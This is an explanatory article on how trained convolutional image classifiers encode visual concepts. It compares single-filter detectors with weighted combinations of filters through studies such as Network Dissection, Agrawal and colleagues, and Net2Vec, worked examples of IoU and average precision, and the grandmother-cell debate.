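# Are visual concepts encoded by single units or by combinations of filters?

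## What does it mean to encode a concept in one unit or in many?

An image classifier takes a photograph, as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "dog" or "kitchen". In a neural network, many layers of arithmetic lie between the photograph and the label, and the units in those layers produce numbers with no description of what they represent. Some of these numbers rise when a particular nameable thing is in the picture, such as a table lamp, a bicycle wheel or a dog. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, disagree about how to interpret this. The network may have a dedicated unit for the concept, or it may spread the concept over many units that each help with other concepts too, in which case units that seem to match a single concept are exceptions. If every concept had its own unit, a person could inspect a network by going through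 the units one at a time. If not, a unit-by-unit list would mislead, and researchers would first have to find the right combinations.

### Filters, activation maps and directions

Much of the evidence comes from convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) in *Image Classification with CNNs*. These networks are built from filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. In their teaching example, the image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour channels, and the filter is 5 by 5 by 3, so it has 75 weights plus a constant called the bias. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and the bias. It repeats this across the image, moving the filter one pixel at a time. The filter fits at 28 positions along each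 side, so the result is a 28 by 28 grid of responses, called the filter's activation map. A high number means the patch at that position matches the filter's pattern well. The network then usually applies a simple function, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

A layer has many filters, and here "unit" means one filter together with its map. Six filters, for example, produce six maps. If each map is 28 by 28, the stack can also be read as a 28 by 28 grid with a list of six numbers at each position. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet recognition challenge in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each producing a 55 by 55 map, according to the course notes in Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters. A filter in a deeper layer spans the full depth of its input, so it computes a weighted sum over many units and can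 use them in combination.

The list of numbers at one position is a vector, and the space of all such vectors has one axis per unit. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, writes each unit as a vector with a 1 in its own slot and 0 everywhere else. Any other set of weights picks out another direction in the same space. If the units' responses are a₁, a₂, … a_K, the response along a direction with weights w is

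w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that excite chosen parts of a network, gives an example of combining units. Adding a unit for "black and white" to a unit for "mosaic" produces a direction that responds most strongly to black-and-white mosaics.

A single unit is a special case of a combination. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) point out that choosing one filter amounts to choosing a weight vector with a single non-zero entry. The best combination can therefore never score below the best unit on the same data, so the question is how much better it does, and why.

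A basis is a set of axes that can describe every vector, and the units provide only one of many possible bases. Rotating the axes changes the vectors' coordinates but loses no information. The units' axes may be special, in which case researchers call them a privileged basis, but this should be tested rather than assumed.

### How Network Dissection labels a unit

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made naming units a routine procedure. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with human labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they find the level that its responses exceed at only 0.5% of positions across the collection. They enlarge the unit's map to the size of the label mask and keep the regions above that level, which gives a binary mask M. They then compare M with the human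 mask L for each concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either, with both counts summed over the images that carry labels of the concept's category. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since an overlap of about 8% of each mask is enough when M and L cover equal areas. Bau and colleagues also warn that the method cannot identify a unit's match to something absent from Broden.

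The procedure keeps only each unit's highest-scoring label, so a unit that passes the threshold for both "dog" and "cat" is counted under only one of them. This is one reason to be careful when interpreting the label.

### Sufficiency, exclusivity and use

"This unit encodes dog" can mean that the unit alone is enough to detect dogs (sufficiency), that it responds to nothing else (exclusivity), or that the network relies on it to recognise dogs (use). Fong and Vedaldi focus on sufficiency and exclusivity. People easily confuse the three claims, so it helps to consider an invented network in which some of them hold and others don't.

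Suppose unit A outputs 10 on every dog, 4 on every car and 0 on everything else, and the later layers give it a weight of zero. A is sufficient for detecting dogs, because a threshold of 7 separates them from everything else. But it is not exclusive to dogs, since it also responds to cars, and the network doesn't use it. Unit B outputs 10 on Dalmatians and 0 on everything else, including other dogs, and the later layers ignore it too. B is exclusive to dogs but misses nearly all of them. Unit C responds to fur, whether on dogs, cats or rugs, and the later layers add its response to those of a snout unit and an ear unit to recognize dogs. Setting C to zero makes the network miss some dogs, so the network uses C to recognize them, even though C is neither sufficient for detecting dogs nor exclusive to them.

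Sufficiency and exclusivity need different kinds of evidence. One can test sufficiency by scoring the unit as a detector. Exclusivity is harder to establish, because a single counterexample disproves it and nobody can show a unit every possible image. *Feature Visualization* includes a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and someone who looked only at cats would miss the other responses. Studies of brains face the same difficulty. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), discuss a recording study in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to another. The neuron might be tuned to that face, or to some detail that is rare among those 27 faces and common outside them.

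To test whether a network uses a unit, one has to intervene by setting the unit to zero (an ablation) and seeing what the network loses. Plaut and McClelland describe an unusually clear case, a 1981 model of reading with a layer of letter units and, above it, a layer with one unit per word. If the unit for "time" is removed, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word. Ablations are harder to interpret in real networks. If two units do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

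### Local, sparse and distributed codes

A concept can be "spread over many units" in at least two ways. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes them using a set of coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which makes sixteen objects, and each unit is either on or off.

A local code gives each of the sixteen objects its own unit. This looks wasteful but is very flexible. The code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without mixing up their colors and shapes, and a unit in the next layer can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles.

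Thorpe uses the term semi-local code, and others use sparse code, for a code with one unit per colour and one per shape. With four colours and four shapes, this takes eight units, compared with sixteen if each combination has its own unit, and each unit still has a plain meaning. But a red circle with a blue square activates the same four units as a blue circle with a red square.

A dense, fully distributed code needs only four units, because four on-off units have sixteen patterns, enough to give each object its own. In this code, no unit means anything by itself, and most colours and shapes can't be picked out even by a weighted sum of units.

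Olah argues that Thorpe's examples differ in two independent respects, composition and superposition, rather than lying along a single scale from local to distributed. In composition, several units together describe an object because it has several features, such as "green" and "square". In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, along overlapping directions. Thorpe's semi-local code uses only composition, the dense code uses only superposition, and the semi-distributed code uses both. In the semi-distributed code, units A and B firing together mean green, and D and E together mean square, so it makes sense to name the pairs rather than the individual units.

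Composition and superposition both use a layer's limited set of activation patterns, so more of one leaves fewer patterns for the other. Four on-off features that can occur in any combination need all sixteen on-off patterns of four units, leaving none for a fifth feature. If only one feature ever occurs at a time, the same four units can distinguish sixteen features, although recovering them takes more than a weighted sum. Natural images fall between these two cases. Most features, such as a dog's head, are absent from most images, so many combinations almost never occur, and a network can use their patterns to represent other features.

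Olah sets aside one further case as trivial, but it matters for anyone interpreting units one by one. A layer's features might be cleanly separated from one another but lie along directions that don't line up with its units. Each unit would then respond to a mix of features even without superposition. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda, which says that superposition makes units polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated concepts), but that units can be polysemantic without it.

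Looking for concepts by fitting weights can also mislead, because a weighted combination can detect a concept accurately even if the network never represents it separately. In the local code, the sum of the four units for red objects detects "red" perfectly, but the code has no feature for red itself, only features for a red circle, a red square and so on.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

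Psychologists debated this question long before researchers studied it in image networks. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers defends the view that single neurons code for familiar categories, such as a well-known person, an object or a word. In his view, the neuron may respond weakly to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron fires beyond some threshold. This is close to saying that one neuron is sufficient to encode a category, without requiring it to respond to that category exclusively. The majority view is that each category is a pattern over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

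In their reply to an earlier paper by Bowers, Plaut and McClelland make two points that apply directly to visual concepts. First, a code is local or distributed only relative to a set of entities. In the reading model, the letter units are local for letters and distributed for words. By the same reasoning, a layer with one unit per breed would be local for terriers and distributed for dogs. Second, the number of units active at once is separate from how unrelated the things are that any one unit responds to, so a code can have very few active units even if single units respond to unrelated things.

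Their sharpest objection concerns which things get their own unit. They ask whether a person has a neuron for one particular tulip on the dining table, or for a slice of toast eaten one morning in 2009. Bowers answers that nobody ever proposed this. The theory covers only familiar categories, so a general tulip unit is enough unless the person can tell that tulip from the others. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the brain would run out of neurons. It is a weaker answer to their further complaint that, wherever the theorist stops subdividing toast, the unit will fail to capture some distinction that matters in some context. Bowers, Martin and Gale have since repeated, in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, that the theory is about familiar stimuli.

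Part of the disagreement is over what "codes for" means. Plaut and McClelland suspect that Bowers means where the system's knowledge of a thing is located, which is a claim about use, while nearly all his evidence is about what neurons respond to. Evidence for coding by many units can have the same problem. Bowers agrees with critics of a 2017 study of face cells in monkeys that a classifier may decode a stimulus from a group of neurons even when those neurons are unimportant for the function in question.

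### The counting argument

Fong and Vedaldi argue that some concepts must be encoded by combinations of filters, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units, while Broden lists 1,197 concepts and leaves out many others. If conv5 has to represent all of these concepts, not every concept can have its own unit.

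That argument is sound, but it applies to the list as a whole, not to each concept. "Dog" could have its own unit while rarer concepts share units. The premise is also questionable, because a network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene may not need all 1,197 concepts, and those it does need don't have to be in the same layer. Bau and colleagues find colours and textures mostly in AlexNet's early layers, and more detectors for objects and parts in conv5. The five convolutional layers together have 1,376 units, which is more than the number of concepts in Broden.

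The count also does not favour superposition over composition. A code that represents sixteen coloured shapes with eight units has fewer units than concepts, yet each unit has a clear name. Having 256 units does not limit conv5 to 256 directions either. A layer of n units can hold at most n features without interference, but a high-dimensional space has far more than n directions that are almost at right angles, as the LessWrong post *thoughts on toy models of superposition* explains. A network that tolerates a little interference could therefore give each of Broden's concepts its own direction in conv5 without giving most of them their own unit. Fong and Vedaldi conclude only that the representation must be "at least in part distributed", and they leave the size of that part to be measured for each concept.

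## What did the first studies of filters in image classifiers find?

Between 2014 and 2016, a few years before Net2Vec, four groups tried to match individual filters in trained image classifiers, either AlexNet or the deeper VGG-16, to objects or parts of objects. Three of the groups also tested combinations of filters. Much of the apparent conflict between their conclusions comes from how much of a filter's behaviour each group examined.

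### Naming a unit from its strongest images

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) made the case for single units in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They compared two networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object categories, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene. The scene network received no object labels, so a unit in it that detected lamps would be a by-product of learning to recognise scenes such as bedrooms.

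Zhou and colleagues removed objects from photographs one by one, keeping as little as a scene network needed to classify each photograph correctly. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom photographs and the bookcase in 96% of bookstore photographs, which gave some reason to expect units that detect objects.

To find out what each unit responded to, the researchers ran about 200,000 images through both networks and kept the 60 that activated the unit most strongly. They then covered small patches of each image, at about 5,000 positions, and recorded how the response changed to find the region that mattered. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at these regions, named their common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. The unit's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit the theme.

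About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Of the 256 units in the scene network's pool5 layer, which holds shrunken versions of conv5's maps, 141 detected objects. The number of units that detected a given object correlated more strongly with the object's usefulness for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with its frequency in scene photographs (0.54).

But a kind of object rarely had only one unit that detected it. Fifteen units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a particular type of lamp. The network trained on objects had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs. So even the study most favourable to single units found the concept "lamp" spread over several units, each of which would miss many lamps.

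Precision can't show how many lamps a unit misses, because it covers only 60 of the 200,000 images, or 0.03% of the collection. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, later checked this in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They compared an approximation of Zhou's precision with each unit's hits and false alarms over the whole set. Precision made units look more selective than they were, and the most selective units missed many members of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. This test is strict because it counts only ImageNet's own categories, so a unit for something broader or narrower than a category would do badly on it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already given a reason for caution about judging units by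 their strongest images, since the images that most activated random mixtures of units looked as coherent as those for single units.

### Scoring a filter on every image

A few months before Zhou's study appeared, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) had already pointed out in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* that even if the ten images that activate a filter most strongly are all cats, we still don't know how it responds to other cats. They defined a "grandmother cell" filter for cats as one that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else.

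They scored this with average precision (AP). To compute it, we sort all the images by the filter's response, strongest first. At each cat in the list, we compute the share of images up to and including it that are cats, and AP is essentially the average of these shares. Suppose four of ten images are cats, in places 1, 2, 5 and 10. The shares are 1, 1, 3/5 and 4/10, so the AP is 0.75. The filter would look perfect from the top two images alone, but it would get an AP of 1 only if every cat came before all the other images.

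Agrawal and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with boxes drawn around objects from 20 classes. They fed it the contents of each box and recorded each conv5 filter's largest response anywhere in its map, which gave 256 numbers per object. Then they ranked the filters by AP for each class. They found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, lowering the response threshold on even the best filters admitted many wrong objects well before it captured most of the right ones.

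Filters in conv5 might detect parts rather than whole objects. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested this in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, using 105 annotated parts, such as wheels, heads and tails, from 16 object classes. Their main network was also an AlexNet fine-tuned on PASCAL. They counted every local peak in a filter's activation map as a detection, and considered a detection correct if its box overlapped the part's true box with an IoU of at least 0.4.

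They tested the filters under very favorable conditions. They showed the network only the insides of object boxes, from photographs it had trained on, and for each filter and part they fitted a correction that moved and resized the filter's box. The best single filter in layer 5 averaged an AP of 6.1 out of 100 across the parts without the correction and 19.0 with it.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues score the best single filter for each of 27 parts from seven classes. They don't count how many parts have a good one, but if "good" means an AP above 30, the bar they set for combinations, seven do in layer 5: the bicycle's wheel, the bottle's body, the cat's head, the torsos of the cow and the horse, and a person's head and hair. The best filter for an aeroplane's engine scores only 1.6. Large parts generally did better than small ones, although wheels and human heads did well despite being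 small.

They also repeated something close to Zhou's procedure on the same layer, so the two ways of judging can be compared. Two annotators looked at each filter's ten strongest images for each object class. On average, they matched only 7% of the filters to a part of that class, and most filters to nothing. Yet 59 of the 105 parts had a matching filter by this test, while only 34 passed the AP threshold, even with combinations of filters allowed. This test is easier to pass because it judges a filter on ten strong images rather than on every instance of the part. A filter could also match different parts in different classes, such as one that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

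### How many filters a class or part needs

Agrawal and colleagues then counted how many filters it takes to recognise a class. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns one weight per filter, on all 256 conv5 responses. They ranked the filters by the absolute value of their weights and kept the top one, two, three, five, ten and so on. They trained a new classifier on each subset and compared its AP with that of the full set. The table gives the smallest subsets that reached half and nine tenths of the full set's AP for some classes in the fine-tuned network.

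| Class | Filters for 50% of the full score | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 2 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 30 |
| Dog | 3 | 35 |
| Cow | 10 | 50 |
| Sofa | 15 | 80 |
| Boat | 15 | 80 |
| Bird | 20 | 80 |

Most classes needed around 30 to 40 filters to reach 90% of full performance. Even "person", the clearest case of a class with its own filter, needed ten. This suggests that a single filter can contribute substantially to detecting a few classes, but the rest of the performance comes from many others.

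These counts are rough. The subset sizes jump from 50 to 80, and the filters with the largest weights are not necessarily the best combination of that size, so a smaller set might do as well. The percentages are also relative to each class's full score, so a subset that reaches 50% can still be a poor detector if the full score is low.

The answer also depends on the layer. In fc7, the last layer before the output, one unit was enough for half the full score in 18 of the 20 classes after fine-tuning, and two units reached 90% for cars and for people. Before fine-tuning, every class needed at least eight units to reach 90%. One would expect a fine-tuned layer to need few units per class when it sits next to an output with one unit per class. The conv5 results therefore don't show that the network as a whole uses a distributed code.

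Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether classes share filters, by listing the 50 most important conv5 filters for each class and comparing the lists in pairs. They found little overlap and took this as more evidence of a distributed code. It is hard to see why, since patterns in a distributed code share units, and little overlap would suggest that each class has a group of filters largely to itself. Some overlap was also unavoidable, because the twenty lists had 1,000 entries in total and conv5 has only 256 filters, so the average filter must appear in about four lists.

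Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead pooled the detections of a set of filters without weighting them, so a wheel counts as found if any filter in the set detects it. Because 256 filters form too many possible sets to try them all, they used a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. It started with 200 random sets of about five filters each. It then scored each set by its AP for the part, formed new sets by mixing and altering the better ones, and repeated this for 100 generations.

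In layer 5, the average AP rose from 19.0 for the best single filter to 24.2 for the best set, which had about 19 filters. The gain varied widely. The AP for a cow's head rose from 24.6 to 41.7 with 34 filters, but for a person's head, no combination the search tried did better than a single filter, which had an AP of 58.2.

Simply using more filters didn't help. Pooling all 256 lowered the average to 9.2, because irrelevant filters add false detections. Pooling only the filters with the best individual scores, as many as the search had chosen, gave 18.8, slightly worse than a single filter. The best individual filters often detect the same view of a part, whereas the search chose filters that complement each other, such as ones for large and small wheels. This is consistent with Zhou's finding that six units detected different kinds of lamp.

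The gain of 5.2 points may overstate the benefit of combining filters, because the search chose its sets on the same photographs used to score them, and a search over so many sets can find some that score well by chance. It could also understate the benefit, because pooling detections is a weak way to combine filters. Unlike a weighted sum, pooling can't represent a part that is present only when two filters fire together.

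### Combinations found without labels

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for combinations in the activations themselves, whereas both of the earlier studies used labels to choose theirs. They took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and showed it pictures of six kinds of vehicle, one kind at a time. At many positions in the pool4 layer, they recorded the responses of its 512 filters as a vector. They scaled each vector to length 1 and grouped similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the data and assigns each point to the nearest. After merging similar groups, they had 176 for cars.

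Each cluster then served as a part detector, which fired when the activation vector f at a position came close enough to the cluster's centre c. This is nearer to a weighted sum than it sounds. Since f has length 1, the squared distance is

‖f − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2(c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_K f_K),

so the distance shrinks exactly as the weighted sum in the brackets grows. A cluster centre is therefore a direction, with weights that come from the data and not from labels.

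Wang and colleagues compared the best single filter with the best cluster for each annotated point on a vehicle, such as a headlight. They also trained an SVM on the whole vectors with labels. The average AP on cars was 0.38 for single filters, 0.45 for clusters and 0.58 for the SVM. On motorbikes it was 0.35, 0.45 and 0.56. When they annotated 35 parts covering most of a car, clusters scored 0.53 and single filters 0.36, a wider gap than before. Single filters still scored higher on some parts, such as the car's rear window.

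The clusters scored higher than the filters even when there were only 64 clusters against 512 filters, with an average of 0.40 for cars. But the algorithm fitted the clusters to pictures of cars alone, while the filters were shared across a thousand categories. Some of the gap may come from this specialisation rather than from the use of many filters.

The clusters were not exclusive to single parts either. Many responded to two, three or four similar-looking parts, such as side and front windows, and several clusters could correspond to the same part. A follow-up, *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), showed that one can add units to the network that each respond to one cluster. The same pattern is then represented by many units in one layer and by a single unit in the next, like a word in Plaut and McClelland's reading model.

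### What the studies left open

No two of these studies used the same concepts. Zhou's workers typed whatever came to mind, Agrawal and colleagues used 20 whole objects, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used 105 parts, and Wang and colleagues used points and regions on vehicles. Even when the concepts match, the scores aren't comparable. For the wheel of a car, Gonzalez-Garcia's search found sets of about 16 filters with an AP of 39 out of 100, while Wang and colleagues report 0.86 for one filter. The two studies used different networks and different scoring rules, and Wang's detector only had to land within 56 pixels of the right spot. These numbers don't show whether colours, materials or scenes are spread across more or fewer filters than objects are.

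The studies also provide little information about how much each filter contributes to a concept. Agrawal and colleagues had a weight for every filter but used the weights only for ranking, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues either included a filter in a set or left it out. The closest measure of contribution is an ablation that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran for whole objects, removing one layer-5 filter at a time and recording how far the network's score for the correct class fell. On average, only nine of the 256 filters made a clear difference to a given class, and 40% of those matched a part of the object, compared with 7% of all filters.

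Removing the nine filters together lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, and removing all the others instead lowered it by 28.8. The two losses add up to more than the whole score, so one can't simply divide the credit among the filters. The experiment also doesn't show how the network encodes a wheel, because it tested how the network uses filters to recognise a bicycle.

Fong and Vedaldi addressed both gaps. They used Agrawal's procedure, which keeps the filters with the largest weights, on the concepts in Broden. They also treated the weights themselves as a description of how the network encodes each concept.

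## How does Net2Vec compare one filter with many, and what did it find?

Fong and Vedaldi tested a single filter and a weighted combination of filters on the same two tasks and compared their scores for each concept. Segmentation means marking the part of an image that the concept covers, and classification means telling images that contain the concept from images that don't. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and did not change the network's own weights. The segmentation task covers 682 concepts and excludes scenes and textures, which Broden labels only for whole images. The classification task covers 1,189 concepts, all but eight of those in Broden.

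### Marking a concept with one filter

For single filters, they reused Network Dissection's masks, which keep the top 0.5% of each filter's responses across Broden. Write T_k for filter k's threshold. They compare a filter's mask M with the human mask L by a score they call set IoU:

set IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where both sums run over the images x that contain the concept. Adding up the pixels before dividing gives large objects more influence than small ones. Suppose a mask finds 900 of the 1,000 dog pixels in one picture and none of the 10 dog pixels in another, with no false alarms. The set IoU is 900/1,010, or 0.89, although the average of the two pictures' own IoUs is only 0.45.

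For each concept, Net2Vec picks the filter with the highest set IoU on training images and scores it on separate validation images. Using separate images guards against rewarding a filter that did well by chance, which may have inflated Gonzalez-Garcia's scores.

### Marking a concept with many filters

The combination uses the same thresholds. Write 1[A_k > T_k] for a number that is 1 where filter k's response A_k is above its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The combined mask is

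M(x; w) = σ(w₁·1[A₁ > T₁] + w₂·1[A₂ > T₂] + … + w_K·1[A_K > T_K]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A position belongs to the mask if the result is above 0.5, which happens exactly when the weighted sum is above zero. The list of weights w is the concept vector, and each concept gets its own.

Suppose a dog covers 20 of the 100 positions in a picture. Filter A fires at 8 of the dog's positions and 2 outside it, so its IoU is 8/22, or 0.36. Filter B fires at 9 different dog positions and 3 different positions outside the dog, so its IoU is 9/23, or 0.39. If both filters get a weight of +1, the mask contains every position where either fires. That gives 17 dog positions and 5 false positives, for an IoU of 17/25, or 0.68.

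Now add a filter for grass that happens to fire at those five false positives, and give it a weight of −2.

| Positions | Number | A | B | Grass | Weighted sum | In the mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, where A fires | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Dog, where B fires | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Dog, where neither fires | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Grass, where A fires | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
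| Grass, where B fires | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| Everything else | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The false positives disappear and the IoU rises to 17/20, or 0.85. The grass filter's own IoU with the dog is zero, so ranking filters one at a time would miss it, even though it accounts for a sizeable part of the final score.

The sum has no constant term, which limits what it can detect. Suppose a dog were present only where A and B both fired. Each filter would need a weight of zero or less to avoid marking a dog where it fired alone, but two such weights can't add up to a positive number. So these two filters could never mark the dog correctly, although a weighted sum with a constant could.

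The score also depends on which images are counted. Network Dissection lowers a dog filter's score if it fires in a picture showing only a cat, whereas Net2Vec's set IoU leaves that picture out. If A and B also fired at 15 positions on a cat in a second picture, their combined score would stay at 0.68 by Net2Vec's rule but fall to 17/40, or 0.43, if the second picture counted. Set IoU therefore measures sufficiency in a narrow sense, namely whether a mask can outline a concept in images known to contain it. It doesn't measure exclusivity, and its scores aren't comparable with Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04.

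### How the weights are learned

Fong and Vedaldi fit the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them a little in whatever direction improves a target. The target here is the average, over all pixels, of

α·M·L + (1 − α)·(1 − M)·(1 − L),

where L is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere. The first term rewards marking the concept and the second rewards leaving the rest unmarked. The constant α is 1 minus the average share of an image that the concept fills.

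In the dog example, α is 0.8. A mask that marks every position would earn 20 × 0.8 = 16 points, and one that marks none would earn 80 × 0.2 = 16, so neither has an advantage. Without the weighting, the empty mask would score fairly well because it is right at 80 of the 100 positions.

This target resembles binary cross-entropy, the standard target for yes-or-no predictions, but without the logarithms. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, call it a "pseudo-BCE" and point out that, unlike binary cross-entropy, it is not convex, so going downhill may not lead to the best solution. For example, at a dog position where the weighted sum is −5, M is 0.007 when it should be close to 1. With logarithms, training would push the sum up about 150 times as strongly at that position. Without them, training can stall on the positions it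 gets most wrong.

The classification task is simpler. Fong and Vedaldi average each filter's responses over all positions, without any threshold, which gives one number ā_k per filter, and they compute

f(x; w, b) = σ(b + w₁ā₁ + w₂ā₂ + … + w_Kā_K).

This time the classifier includes a constant b, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Half of the images contain the concept and half don't, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The second half can include any image without the concept, so the loss penalizes a dog classifier for responding to cats if there are cats in the sample.

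### How much the combinations gained

On validation images, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 91.6% of the segmentation concepts in conv1, and this share fell with depth to 75.7% in conv5. In classification, it was between 85% and 90% in every layer. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, report that combining filters improved set IoU by up to 0.4 and accuracy by up to 0.5.

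So for most of Broden's concepts, the best single filter can't do what the whole layer can. The percentages are a crude summary, though, because they count ties as successes and treat an improvement of 0.001 the same as one of 0.4.

The fall from 91.6% to 75.7% may partly reflect more dedicated filters in deeper layers, but the resolution of the maps also falls. Each conv5 map is only 13 by 13, so small objects become hard to outline with any set of weights. Fong and Vedaldi found a similar effect in GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier, where two layers with 14 by 14 maps did better than later layers with 7 by 7 maps.

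For colours, a combination of filters scored up to four times as high as the best single filter, which is surprising for such simple concepts. Some of this gain comes from the threshold, which lets a single filter mark only 0.5% of the collection. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9%. Even if every pixel a filter marked had the right colour, its IoU for an average colour couldn't exceed about 0.055. The best filters in conv1 score close to this, with 0.035 for green and 0.067 for orange. At this threshold, completely covering an average colour would take at least 19 filters, even if they marked only pixels of that colour.

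The same ceiling applies to any concept that fills a large part of the collection, such as sky or walls. For these concepts, the gain from combining filters is weak evidence of how the network encodes them. The ceiling isn't a problem for rare objects like dogs, or for the classification task, which has no threshold.

Fong and Vedaldi also tested self-supervised networks, which learn from a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Combining filters multiplied the score by 5 to 6 in these networks, compared with 2 to 4 in networks trained on labelled images. One explanation is that labels push a network towards filters for nameable things, while a network trained without them spreads the same things over more filters. But a low starting score can make the ratio large even when the gain is small. A rise from 0.02 to 0.10 is fivefold, while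 the much larger rise from 0.10 to 0.30 is only threefold. The ratios therefore show that single filters are a worse guide to self-supervised networks, but not that those networks represent the concepts better in combination.

### Why the combinations sometimes lost

For nearly a quarter of the segmentation concepts in conv5, the learned combination scored below the best single filter. Since that filter is itself one of the possible combinations, the lower score must come from how the weights were learned, not from how the network encodes those concepts. Either training failed to find good weights, or the weights it found fit the training images too closely to work well on new ones.

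There is evidence for both explanations. For the concepts where combining filters did worse than using the best single filter, Fong and Vedaldi plotted size and number of examples. In segmentation, most of these concepts filled around 1% of an image on average, and a few had too few training examples. In classification, nearly all had fewer than 100 examples.

An object that fills 1% of an image covers fewer than two of conv5's 169 positions, and Fong and Vedaldi say that this makes the weighted target difficult and unstable to optimise. The weighting may cause another problem, because false alarms can greatly reduce IoU while barely reducing the weighted score. Suppose a mask covers the whole of such an object and also 5% of the background. It gets more than 97% of the maximum weighted score, since each background pixel counts for so little. But the false alarms outnumber the object's pixels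 by about five to one, so the IoU is only 0.17. For an object that fills 20% of the image, the same error rate would give an IoU of 0.83.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested how the starting weights affect the optimisation. They used the same target to fit a separate vector to each of 950 images, and counted how often the result had an IoU of exactly zero. In one layer of YOLOv5, an object detector, this happened for 73% of the images when all the weights started at 1, and for 22% when they started at 0. In the MobileNetV3 classifier, it happened for at most 5% of the images, whichever starting point they tried. Their vectors weight the filters' raw responses and are each fitted to a single image, so these rates don't carry over to Net2Vec. But they show that a poor choice of starting weights can make a concept look absent from a layer that contains it.

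Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) later changed the procedure in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. They drop the threshold, so the weights apply to the responses themselves, and train with ordinary weighted cross-entropy because they consider the original target less stable. Both changes would probably reduce the number of concepts for which a single filter outperforms a combination. Dropping the threshold would also remove the ceiling on colours.

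### How many filters a concept needs

To find out how many filters account for most of the score, Fong and Vedaldi followed Agrawal's procedure and retrained on only the F filters with the largest absolute weights. They looked for the value of F at which the score stopped improving.

In segmentation, the average score levelled off at 8, 16 or 128 filters, depending on the category of concept. For objects, 16 is enough, and Mikriukov and colleagues use that number in the sparse version of Net2Vec they compare with their own method. In classification, the score levelled off at about 50 filters, which fits reasonably well with the 30 to 40 that Agrawal and colleagues found for most classes.

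Sixteen filters are about 6% of conv5. If that number is right, objects are encoded by small groups of filters rather than by single filters or evenly across the layer, and a person could still look through the filters that matter for one object.

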